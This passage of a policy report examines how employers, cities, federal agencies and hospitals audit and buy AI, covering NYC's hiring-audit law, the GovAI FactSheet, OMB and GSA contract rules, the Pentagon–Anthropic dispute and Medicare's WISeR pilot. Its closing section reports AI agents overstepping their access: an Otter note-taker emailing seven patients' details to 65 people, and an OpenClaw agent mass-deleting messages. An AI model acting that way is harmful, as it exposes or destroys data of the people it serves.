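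The other explanation is that employers are the wrong people to audit software they did not build. An employer usually cannot see the model or its training data, and its auditor may not be able to either. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to examine an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

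Weak drafting and enforcement are a better explanation than lack of access for why so few employers published anything. An employer can calculate an impact ratio without the model if it knows who applied, who advanced, and their race and sex, just as Michigan's researchers tested the sepsis alert without Epic's formula. Limited access matters more for the quality of the audits, because an employer that finds a low ratio may be unable to tell what caused it or to fix it.

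The law also relies on employers to publish evidence that applicants could use against them. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. The law changed how that company hires, but the change helps applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software discriminate less. Employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human reviewers, so applicants cannot compare the recruiters with the software.

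It would make more sense to split the audit between vendors and employers. Vendors can test a tool for bias, including by age and disability, on far more applicants than any single customer has, and can check whether its scores predict good work. Employers should report what happened to their own applicants at the cut-off score they used. The city has little direct power over vendors based elsewhere, but it could bar employers from using a tool until the vendor has filed its test results, so a vendor that refused would lose its New York customers.

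## City purchasing and the GovAI FactSheet

A city that buys AI for its own departments can write its conditions into the purchase, so it doesn't need a law like Local Law 144, which regulates private employers. To find out how cities use this power, Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who help buy or govern technology in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). The employees described chatbots for residents, licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that plans school bus routes. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended on vendors.

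The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when these cities were just starting to write AI rules. Sixteen of the 19 employees worked in cities with at least 200,000 residents, so small towns are probably worse prepared than the study suggests.

### From a need to a contract

A large public purchase starts when a department describes a need, such as a way to answer residents' questions at night. The city then publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which sets out what it wants, and vendors submit written offers.

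City staff then score the offers. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten evaluators each gave every vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to compare scores and choose three vendors to give live demonstrations.

The city and the winning vendor negotiate a contract, usually starting from templates their lawyers wrote. The contract sets the price and length, and may settle who pays if a resident sues over bias. It can also limit support. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. The council must approve every contract in some cities and has no say in others. Once the tool is running, the city has to oversee it, deal with incidents and decide whether to renew.

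These procedures are meant to prevent corruption and save money. They apply to school buses as well as AI, but they suit AI less well. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use software behind a vendor's paywall, so they agreed to terms before they knew how it would behave with their own residents. Several employees regretted those terms once problems appeared. The standard technology review covered security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems, on the assumption that the software would work as its makers intended. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

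### Why buying software can make policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that governments often buy policy decisions along with machine learning software. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin's courts used in sentencing to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. A defendant named Loomis took his challenge to the state's supreme court, but the courts never established how the software took gender into account. Wisconsin said the software compared each offender with others of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about this, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor.

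Purchasing rules do little to expose such choices. They focus on price, competition and fairness between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. American agencies usually have to give reasons and hear from the public when they make policy openly, but purchasing is largely exempt from those duties. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat buying such software as policymaking, with expert advice, published reasons and public participation. They cite a study in which researchers asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and details of how it was developed.

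One objection is that this would make buying software very slow. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that the argument does not apply to every technology purchase, and a city can buy a spelling checker without a public hearing. But it is not always clear which purchases involve policy decisions. A gunshot detector looks like equipment, but its sensitivity setting affects how often police arrive in a neighbourhood expecting gunfire.

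In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract for MiDAS, a system that included software to detect benefit fraud. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits of performance, and that the system had a 93% false-positive rate. If, as it appears, this means that 93% of its accusations were wrong, a caseworker who rechecked 20 of them would have expected to find about 19 errors. A clause requiring even a simple check like this would have been enough to catch the problem. Kim and Kesari say the replacement, a ten-year contract worth about $78 million, also lacks meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

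### Routes around review

Much of the AI that city staff use never goes through an RFP, a scoring committee or a negotiation.

| Route | Why it escapes the usual review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap purchase | The price is below the threshold for a formal competition | A monthly subscription on a city payment card |
| Free tool | The city pays nothing | An online transcription service |
| Donation | The city treats it as a gift | Police software in New Orleans |
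| Borrowed contract | Another government has already chosen the vendor | A state contract that a city joins |
| Added feature | The city already has a contract | An AI note-taker in meeting software |

A purchasing director told Johnson and colleagues that cities use cost thresholds to direct attention to the riskiest projects, and that they define risk by dollar value. That makes sense for most goods, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it could do. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor, which might have used the information to improve its models.

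The best-known donation was in New Orleans. In 2018 the public learned that the city's police had been using software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual city council debate and vote. Key officials and council members did not know it existed, according to *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025).

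Borrowing a contract, or "piggybacking", saves a city months of work, but the city usually accepts the terms as they are. Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five state AI contracts in one national dataset came through a purchasing programme run by the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO). In a separate analysis, they classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and Utah initiated many of the NASPO agreements. About 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency, and only 2.4%, or roughly 90, dealt with fairness and accountability. More than half of the contracts therefore had no fairness and accountability provisions, and any government that joins one of those contracts also goes without them.

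Borrowed contracts have usually already been through a competition. TXShare, a regional purchasing programme in Texas, offers governments across the country competitively awarded contracts for more than 70 uses of AI "without the need for new RFPs". But a town in another state that uses one of these contracts is relying on officials who were not choosing for its residents.

Features that vendors add after the purchase are the hardest to control. Employees described vendors that refused to let cities opt out of new AI functions or keep city data out of AI training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. A city can replace a meeting tool more easily than the software most of its staff use all day.

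Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI by these routes. Their interviews with 19 people are good evidence that the routes exist but cannot show how much AI comes through each one, and the cities often have no central record to count from. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and beyond, describes similar routes, listing free pilots, grants, university partnerships and built-in features among the "side doors".

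A city can close some of these gaps by reviewing AI tools whether or not it pays for them. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which staff start by filling in a form or opening a ticket. One city also sends donations through a central purchasing review. These arrangements still rely on staff to report the free tools they use, and staff don't open a ticket when a vendor updates its software.

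### Reviewers who can refuse

One city's policy required AI review as part of approving a purchase. An IT director there, whom the study calls Rebecca, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance. The vendor replied that this was "proprietary". Under city policy, that answer was unacceptable, so she rejected the product.

Reviewers in other cities asked similar questions but could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even when vendors failed to meet the city's standards. These reviewers may have been as good at spotting an evasive vendor as those in Rebecca's city, but only Rebecca's city got any protection from it. North Country Hospital's committee has an intermediate level of authority, since it can defer a tool but not refuse it.

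Reviewers can't make much use of their authority if they can't interpret what a vendor tells them. A privacy specialist said her department asked for performance figures but did not know which were good enough. Vendors test on their own private data, so a city cannot fairly compare one vendor's 90% with another's 85%. Employees wanted clear thresholds, but the reform groups have deliberately left each city to decide how much risk it will accept.

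Cities also disagree about who should check a tool after they have bought it. One department wanted to know whether its gunshot detector still worked, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on measuring them, so staff devised their own measures. At least four of the 19 employees said their city evaluated AI itself, and at least seven thought this was the vendor's job. Vendors know their own systems best, but a vendor that finds its detector getting worse has little reason to tell a customer whose contract is coming up for renewal.

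The vendor lost one sale when Rebecca refused, but it could still sell the product in a city where reviewers only advise. Cities hoped to solve this problem by acting together.

### The GovAI Coalition

San José, California, met the same reluctance in 2023 when it asked companies about privacy and their use of data. Its staff talked to other governments and found that they had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November, according to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, and the group launched publicly as the GovAI Coalition in March 2024. Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 government agencies by April 2026. That month the city council voted unanimously to turn it into an independent non-profit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change, according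 to Macasero in The Mercury News.

The coalition publishes free templates that any government can adapt. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), for example, requires a review of every new technology purchase that involves AI. Two other templates deal directly with vendors:

- **The AI FactSheet** has 23 open-ended questions for the vendor. They ask what data it used to train and test the system, how it measures performance, how well the system does, and what the company has done about bias.
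- **The vendor agreement** is an addendum that a city can attach to its contract. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, put them right and give the city a way to monitor and audit performance.

A city can enforce the duties in the vendor agreement, but a FactSheet on its own only describes the AI system. The city could write the FactSheet into the contract, as hospitals could with the contents of their model cards. Most of the cities in the 2025 study planned to adopt only the parts of the templates that mattered most to them.

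San José's Digital Privacy Office sorts each purchase by risk and lets low-risk tools through quickly. For a high-risk tool, the office carries out an impact assessment and requires a FactSheet, which cybersecurity and privacy staff review before testing begins. The office has no budget line of its own, which suggests that other cities could start with their existing staff, though not every city has a team that knows as much about AI.

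The templates have spread beyond the founding cities. Washington, D.C., includes a FactSheet template in its *AI Procurement Handbook*, along with instructions for monitoring tools after purchase and handling later changes to the technology.

### What vendors wrote

Three of the researchers behind the 2025 study worked with a new colleague on a follow-up, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in government. Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then settled their disagreements. The criteria came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

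Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven gave a substantive answer. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Vendors who gave better answers named the kind of data, such as old project files from cities' permit departments, but rarely named the cities. A model trained on permits from large coastal cities might do poorly in a small inland town, and the buyer would have no warning.

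Twenty-one of the 39 reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. None had used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products.

Some vendors may have told individual cities more in private, and 39 is a small share of the hundreds that have used the form. But the sample included non-public FactSheets, so publicity can't explain every answer that lacked detail. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the technical quality of the answers. The researchers took part in coalition meetings and worked with its leaders, which could have made them lenient, but their results are unflattering.

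### Why the forms read like advertising

The coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable registry so that one government can use what another has collected. The registry also serves as advertising for vendors. Someone from a small company told the researchers that they wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on their entry. Vendors wrote that their products would "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless" support, and some answered the question about performance by stating how much time their product saved. One claimed that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70% to 90%. That figure may well be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

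Vendors also had reasons to leave things out. Public records laws can force a government to release what a company sends it, so even a private answer may reach a competitor. Several vendors regarded their methods as their main advantage over rivals. The fear of being copied is more reasonable for the instructions and fine-tuning behind a product than for its error rate, since a competitor can't copy a system just by knowing how often it is wrong. But publishing an error rate can lose a vendor sales, especially if rivals publish nothing.

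Other vendors could not answer. Many build on a model such as GPT-4 and don't know what its maker trained it on. But they can still test their finished product, so they have a much better reason to leave the training data section blank than the performance section.

One buyer, a finance specialist in a city government, wanted to know only how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Hospitals faced a related difficulty. Federal model cards were compulsory, but it was unclear whether anyone read them.

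Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation, but they do not recommend abandoning it. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "mandatory human review", the city can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone and want cities to add audits, pilots and tests.

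This is a sensible way to use the form, but the evidence that it helps comes only from the participants' own accounts. Nobody has compared purchases with and without a FactSheet to see which produced better tools. A conversation also requires a city employee who knows what to ask next, and small cities are the least likely to have one. The conversation should take place before the city signs the contract, while the vendor could still lose the sale.

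How a city scores the answers also affects which vendor wins. Suppose an RFP awards up to 40 points for price and 5 for disclosure, and two vendors are equal on everything else. One publishes its test results and earns 5 points for disclosure and 34 for price. The other is cheaper but discloses nothing, so it earns 40 points for price and none for disclosure, and wins by 40 points to 39. Rebecca's city avoided this outcome because its policy treated missing performance data as a reason to stop, whatever the price.

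### Whether joint buying changes the market

Sharma and Adler (2024) argue in *The Power of the Collective Purse* that if state and local governments made the same demands, vendors would have a strong reason to comply and might offer the improved products to private customers as well. These governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice the federal government's $586 billion. Vendors would also benefit from filling in one form instead of dozens. Sharma and Adler report that coalition members struggled to get FactSheets when they asked alone and had more success together.

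The coalition has less leverage than the comparison with collective bargaining suggests. The $1.3 trillion covers all public purchasing, of which AI is a tiny part. A union can also call a strike, whereas coalition members choose which templates to use and sign their own contracts. Sharma and Adler themselves doubt that the coalition can match the power of the largest AI companies. A small firm that sells mainly to cities might change its product to keep them as customers, but Microsoft has much less reason to.

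Getting a vendor to fill in a form is also easier than getting it to change a product, and there is little public evidence that buyers have achieved such changes. Johnson and colleagues mention cities that negotiated safeguards, but describe no product that a vendor altered as a result. In their most detailed success story, a drone company disclosed where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city changed its own rules to keep the drones out of those places. San José improved a Vietnamese translation model by 5% to 10%, but the city did this itself, using data from its residents' queries. A government employee interviewed for the 2026 study described a vendor and an agency improving a system together over time, though the study does not identify the product or the changes.

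Shared contracts may give the coalition more influence than shared forms. It has set up the *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* with Pavilion, a company that helps governments find existing contracts, so that agencies can look for ones to join. Joining another government's contract is one way agencies acquire AI without local review, but it can spread strong terms as easily as weak ones. If San José negotiated a right to audit a chatbot and let other governments join the contract, a town with no AI staff would get the same right without negotiating for it, though it would still need someone to carry out the audit.

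### Turning principles into tender terms

European buyers also have model clauses. Kim and Kesari note that the clauses accompanying the EU's AI Act vary with a system's risk, so a city would ask more of a vendor selling software that ranks benefit claims than of one selling a tool that summarises meetings. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to produce technical documentation (from December 2027 for hiring software). Once that duty applies, a European buyer can ask for a document the vendor must already have, whereas the document an American city asks for may not exist yet.

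In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), researchers in Finland, propose a way to make such requirements harder to evade. They turn a principle, such as human control, into something specific that the software must do, then put that into one of three kinds of tender term. The examples below apply their scheme to an imaginary city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing.

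| Kind of term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | Excludes any bid that does not meet it | The chatbot must pass a resident to a member of staff on request and keep a record of both answers |
| Evaluation criterion | Gives better bids more points | More points for answers that show which city rule they rely on |
| Acceptance condition | Sets a test that the product must pass before use | At least 90% of answers to the city's own test questions must be correct |

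The acceptance condition addresses two of the problems that American cities described. The city runs its own test instead of relying on the vendor's private one, and it can sign a contract to get access without having to accept a product that fails. Suppose housing staff put 200 real questions to the chatbot and judge 170 of the answers correct. That is 85%, with a margin of error from about 80% to 90%, so a vendor's claim of 90% would be doubtful. At three minutes a question, the test would take ten hours of staff time.

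Abbasi and colleagues developed their scheme from earlier research and have not yet tried it in real tenders, so it shows what a Finnish city could demand rather than current practice. Strict terms can also put vendors off, and a town of 5,000 people that insists on 99% accuracy may receive no bids. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the most stringent contract is not a failsafe.

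Small towns could get more from tests that larger cities have already run. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition help governments share their experiences as customers. These accounts would be more informative than another FactSheet because the vendor wouldn't write them. If the first city to buy a housing chatbot shared its 200 questions and the results, a town joining the same contract would know what to expect. The town could then ask the chatbot a few dozen questions about local rules the first city doesn't have, and repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

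## The US federal government as a buyer of AI

A town usually needs other towns to ask for the same change before a vendor will alter its product, but the federal government can put one clause into the contracts of dozens of agencies, and a vendor that refuses it may lose business with all of them. Since 2025 the government has used that bargaining power to demand more testing and disclosure from AI companies, and also fewer limits on how it may use their models.

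### Rules for using and buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025, signed by its director, Russell Vought. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) sets rules for using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) sets rules for buying it.

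M-25-21 places its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime, screening applicants for federal jobs and allocating care under public insurance. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

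| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results, if necessary by sending the system inputs and examining its outputs |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and get a review from someone who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its setting |
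| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet these practices. This is a much stronger check than most of the city reviewers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues could apply, because they could only give advice. A similar rule would have required Michigan's unemployment agency to test its fraud software before accusing anyone.

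Agencies can avoid the required practices in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency can also decide that a system is not a principal basis for its decisions. If OMB presumes the use to be high-impact, the agency must put that decision in writing and publish a summary of it. New York employers can similarly decide that software plays too small a part in hiring for Local Law 144 to apply, but they don't have to disclose that decision.

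M-25-22 requires agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to test competing products before they choose one. Contracts must let the agency keep testing afterwards, for instance every quarter, and require the vendor to provide the necessary access and time. The agency must use data for its own evaluations that resemble real cases and that the vendor cannot see. A vendor that knew the test questions could tune its product to them and still do badly on other questions.

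M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet a performance standard before introducing a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one fails. Such a term could have helped Emory when a new model made its drafted replies wordier. But the memorandum does not cover common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors, which are among the products most likely to gain new AI features without a new purchase.

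OMB also told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, to set up an online collection of advice and tools for buying AI. Only the federal executive branch can use it, so it doesn't help local governments that are considering the same products.

### "Unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB put it into effect that December with a third memorandum, M-26-04, which applies to large language models. The memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets out two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be politically neutral, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks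 for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that break the principles, and at least one card describing the model, system or data. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

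In the same month, the administration proposed abolishing model cards for hospitals. The hospital rule covered different software, but the two decisions are hard to reconcile. OMB treats a model card as the minimum a federal buyer needs, while health officials decided that a similar document was of little use to hospitals, many of which have less expertise than a federal department.

Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The testing rules in M-25-22 partly address self-evaluation. The second criticism is largely right, because agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they should amend a contract before extending it.

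Neutrality is also much harder to test than accuracy. An agency can check whether a model gives the right date for a treaty. To check for political bias, it might ask the model to write a speech for each of two rival candidates and compare the results. That could reveal unequal treatment, but reviewers would still disagree about whether a summary of the abortion debate was neutral, and the agency that holds the contract would make the final decision.

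### GSA's contract clause

In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It protected the government's data well by barring vendors from training models on the data and requiring them to log any access by their staff and delete the data when the contract ended. The government could also test the live system with its own benchmarks, without having to show them to the vendor.

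But the draft also gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under the draft, vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so they could have complied by removing filters and standing instructions. It is unclear how the rule would have applied to refusals that came from a model's training.

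Vendors objected, and GSA published a new draft in June. The new version limited the licence to the purposes set out in each contract and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for models under American control, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious objections. GSA then changed the clause again.

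| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any "AI capabilities" the government buys | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Language models the government buys to process its data, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | Required, without that example | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
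| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and that turning it into a regulation would require another round of public comment. Officials can also add the clause to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add it in November to the standing contracts that many agencies order from.

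The October clause covers the document tools that M-25-22 leaves out, and lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. A vendor must report within seven days any material change that weakens its safeguards or makes answers less truthful. That notice can come after the change, so a chatbot that answers 2,000 questions a day could give 14,000 answers with weaker safeguards before the agency heard about it.

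The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA dropped the "any lawful purpose" licence from its standard terms in June, but agencies can still ask for it in individual contracts.

### The Department of Defense and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already made that demand of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)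 takes the following sequence from the appeals court's opinion:

- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- **February 24:** He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk".
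- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. That period ended on September 2.

Hegseth relied on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone could sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, for example to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. The designation went further than cancelling a contract because it also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

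Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made two designations under different laws. It argued that the government's action was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

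Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. By the start of December 2026, it had won a ruling on one designation and lost on the other. The appeals court decided whether the department had legal grounds to exclude Claude, not whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters, Congress and the courts for what the armed forces do. A vendor that blocks a lawful use substitutes its own judgement for a decision that the public can change. Several vendors with different rules would also be hard to manage, because an officer would have to know what each company forbids, and a vendor might decide during an operation that the department had broken its terms. The department also has its own rules, including a directive on autonomous weapons.

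The argument for Anthropic is partly that companies ordinarily choose what to sell and on what terms. OpenAI and Microsoft restrict how hospitals can use their models, and few people see that as a threat to democracy. A maker may also know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets without a person, while a customer might discover this only by using it.

"Lawful" can also be a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. American agencies can lawfully buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers. They could never employ enough people to study the records of millions of citizens, but an AI model could study them. The department's own lawyers would usually decide first whether such a use was lawful. Much of it would be secret, so voters might not know to object.

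Both arguments are compatible with the two sides ending their contract. The government has good reason not to depend on a vendor whose terms it rejects, and the vendor can accept losing the contract. The designation is harder to justify on democratic grounds alone, because the department could have bought another model without restricting what its contractors used. Justifying it also requires the claim that Claude was a security risk wherever it was used in the department's work, a claim the majority accepted.

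Whatever its legal merits, the designation means that the next vendor that wants to keep a limit on use will risk its sales to defence contractors as well as its own contract with the department. A single vendor's refusal also does little to prevent a use if its competitors accept the government's terms. In Kraakman's theory, gatekeepers are likewise effective only if the other party cannot find a laxer one.

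The Department of Defense asked for fewer safeguards, whereas proposals to improve public purchasing, including joint buying by cities, tend to assume that a stronger buyer will ask for more. GSA's March draft clause would have extended a similar demand to civilian agencies. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released the draft after the government's break with Anthropic, but the clause is dated February, so GSA may have started work on it earlier.

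OMB's memo M-25-21 lists the use of force that could seriously injure people as a high-impact use of AI, but excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. Its minimum practices for testing and appeals therefore do not cover many of the uses with the most serious consequences.

### AI reviews in Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, uses AI companies to help decide what it pays for. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Six companies, each responsible for one state, use AI and their own clinicians to review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

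CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests. CMS says patients are protected because a licensed clinician, not software alone, must make any decision not to pay.

CMS is better placed to check its vendors than any single hospital, because it can compare six companies doing the same job.

One useful comparison would be how much the human reviewers change. Suppose that one company's AI approved 60% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 80% after human review. For every 1,000 requests, that would mean

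600 approved by the AI,
200 more approved after human review, and
200 not approved.

If clinicians did not overturn any of the AI's approvals, they approved 200 of the 400 requests that the AI had not approved. A cautious system might approve only the clearest cases and send the rest to a person, so this would not prove that the AI was wrong half the time. But if CMS treated the AI's failure to approve as a refusal, 200 patients in every 1,000 would lose coverage that a clinician thought they should have. CMS also could not tell from these figures whether the clinicians' 200 refusals were correct. To check, it could ask independent doctors to review a sample of them, along with some of the AI's approvals.

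M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance, so its minimum practices are meant for programmes like WISeR. The memo exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration, but WISeR fits that exemption poorly because it covers six states and runs for six years.

Those practices require agencies to monitor high-impact AI, but not to publish what they find. If an agency keeps its results private, a doctor deciding whether to challenge a refusal cannot know how often clinicians disagree with the software, and other insurers considering the same companies cannot learn from the agency's findings. CMS could publish the same four figures for each company every quarter: requests received, approvals by the AI, approvals by clinicians, and refusals reversed on appeal.

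## Approving AI agents and fast-changing models

In Medicare's pilot, officials can compare the software's advice with what a clinician decided. With an AI agent, there may be nothing to compare, because the agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, files and accounts. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task, passes it to a person or stops. They argue that hospitals must now govern the steps an agent takes as well as the answer it gives.

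According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, a note-taking agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions about seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Even an accurate summary would have breached the patients' privacy. The harm came from the agent's access to a calendar and its ability to send email, which a test of its notes would not have covered.

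Many hospitals will soon have to make decisions about agents. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations had agents in production and another 44% said they were testing them. Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security, so it benefits from concern about agents.

### A university bans an agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can use their files, browser and online accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said her copy had suddenly begun mass-deleting her messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). A Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its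 Use*. China's government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

The University of Helsinki (2026) banned OpenClaw from its centrally managed devices on 7 May. It had already found the program on some of them, but nobody had reported any damage. The university based its decision on how the program works and how much it can access, and judged the risk to personal and non-public data unacceptable. The ban also covers similar agents, because an open-source project can reappear under a new name. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and MoltBot.

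AI researchers at Helsinki can apply to a dean for an exception. They must run the agent in an isolated environment, give it dedicated accounts with limited rights, and let it process only open or synthetic data. These conditions limit the damage the agent can do if it goes wrong, and they apply regardless of how good it is.

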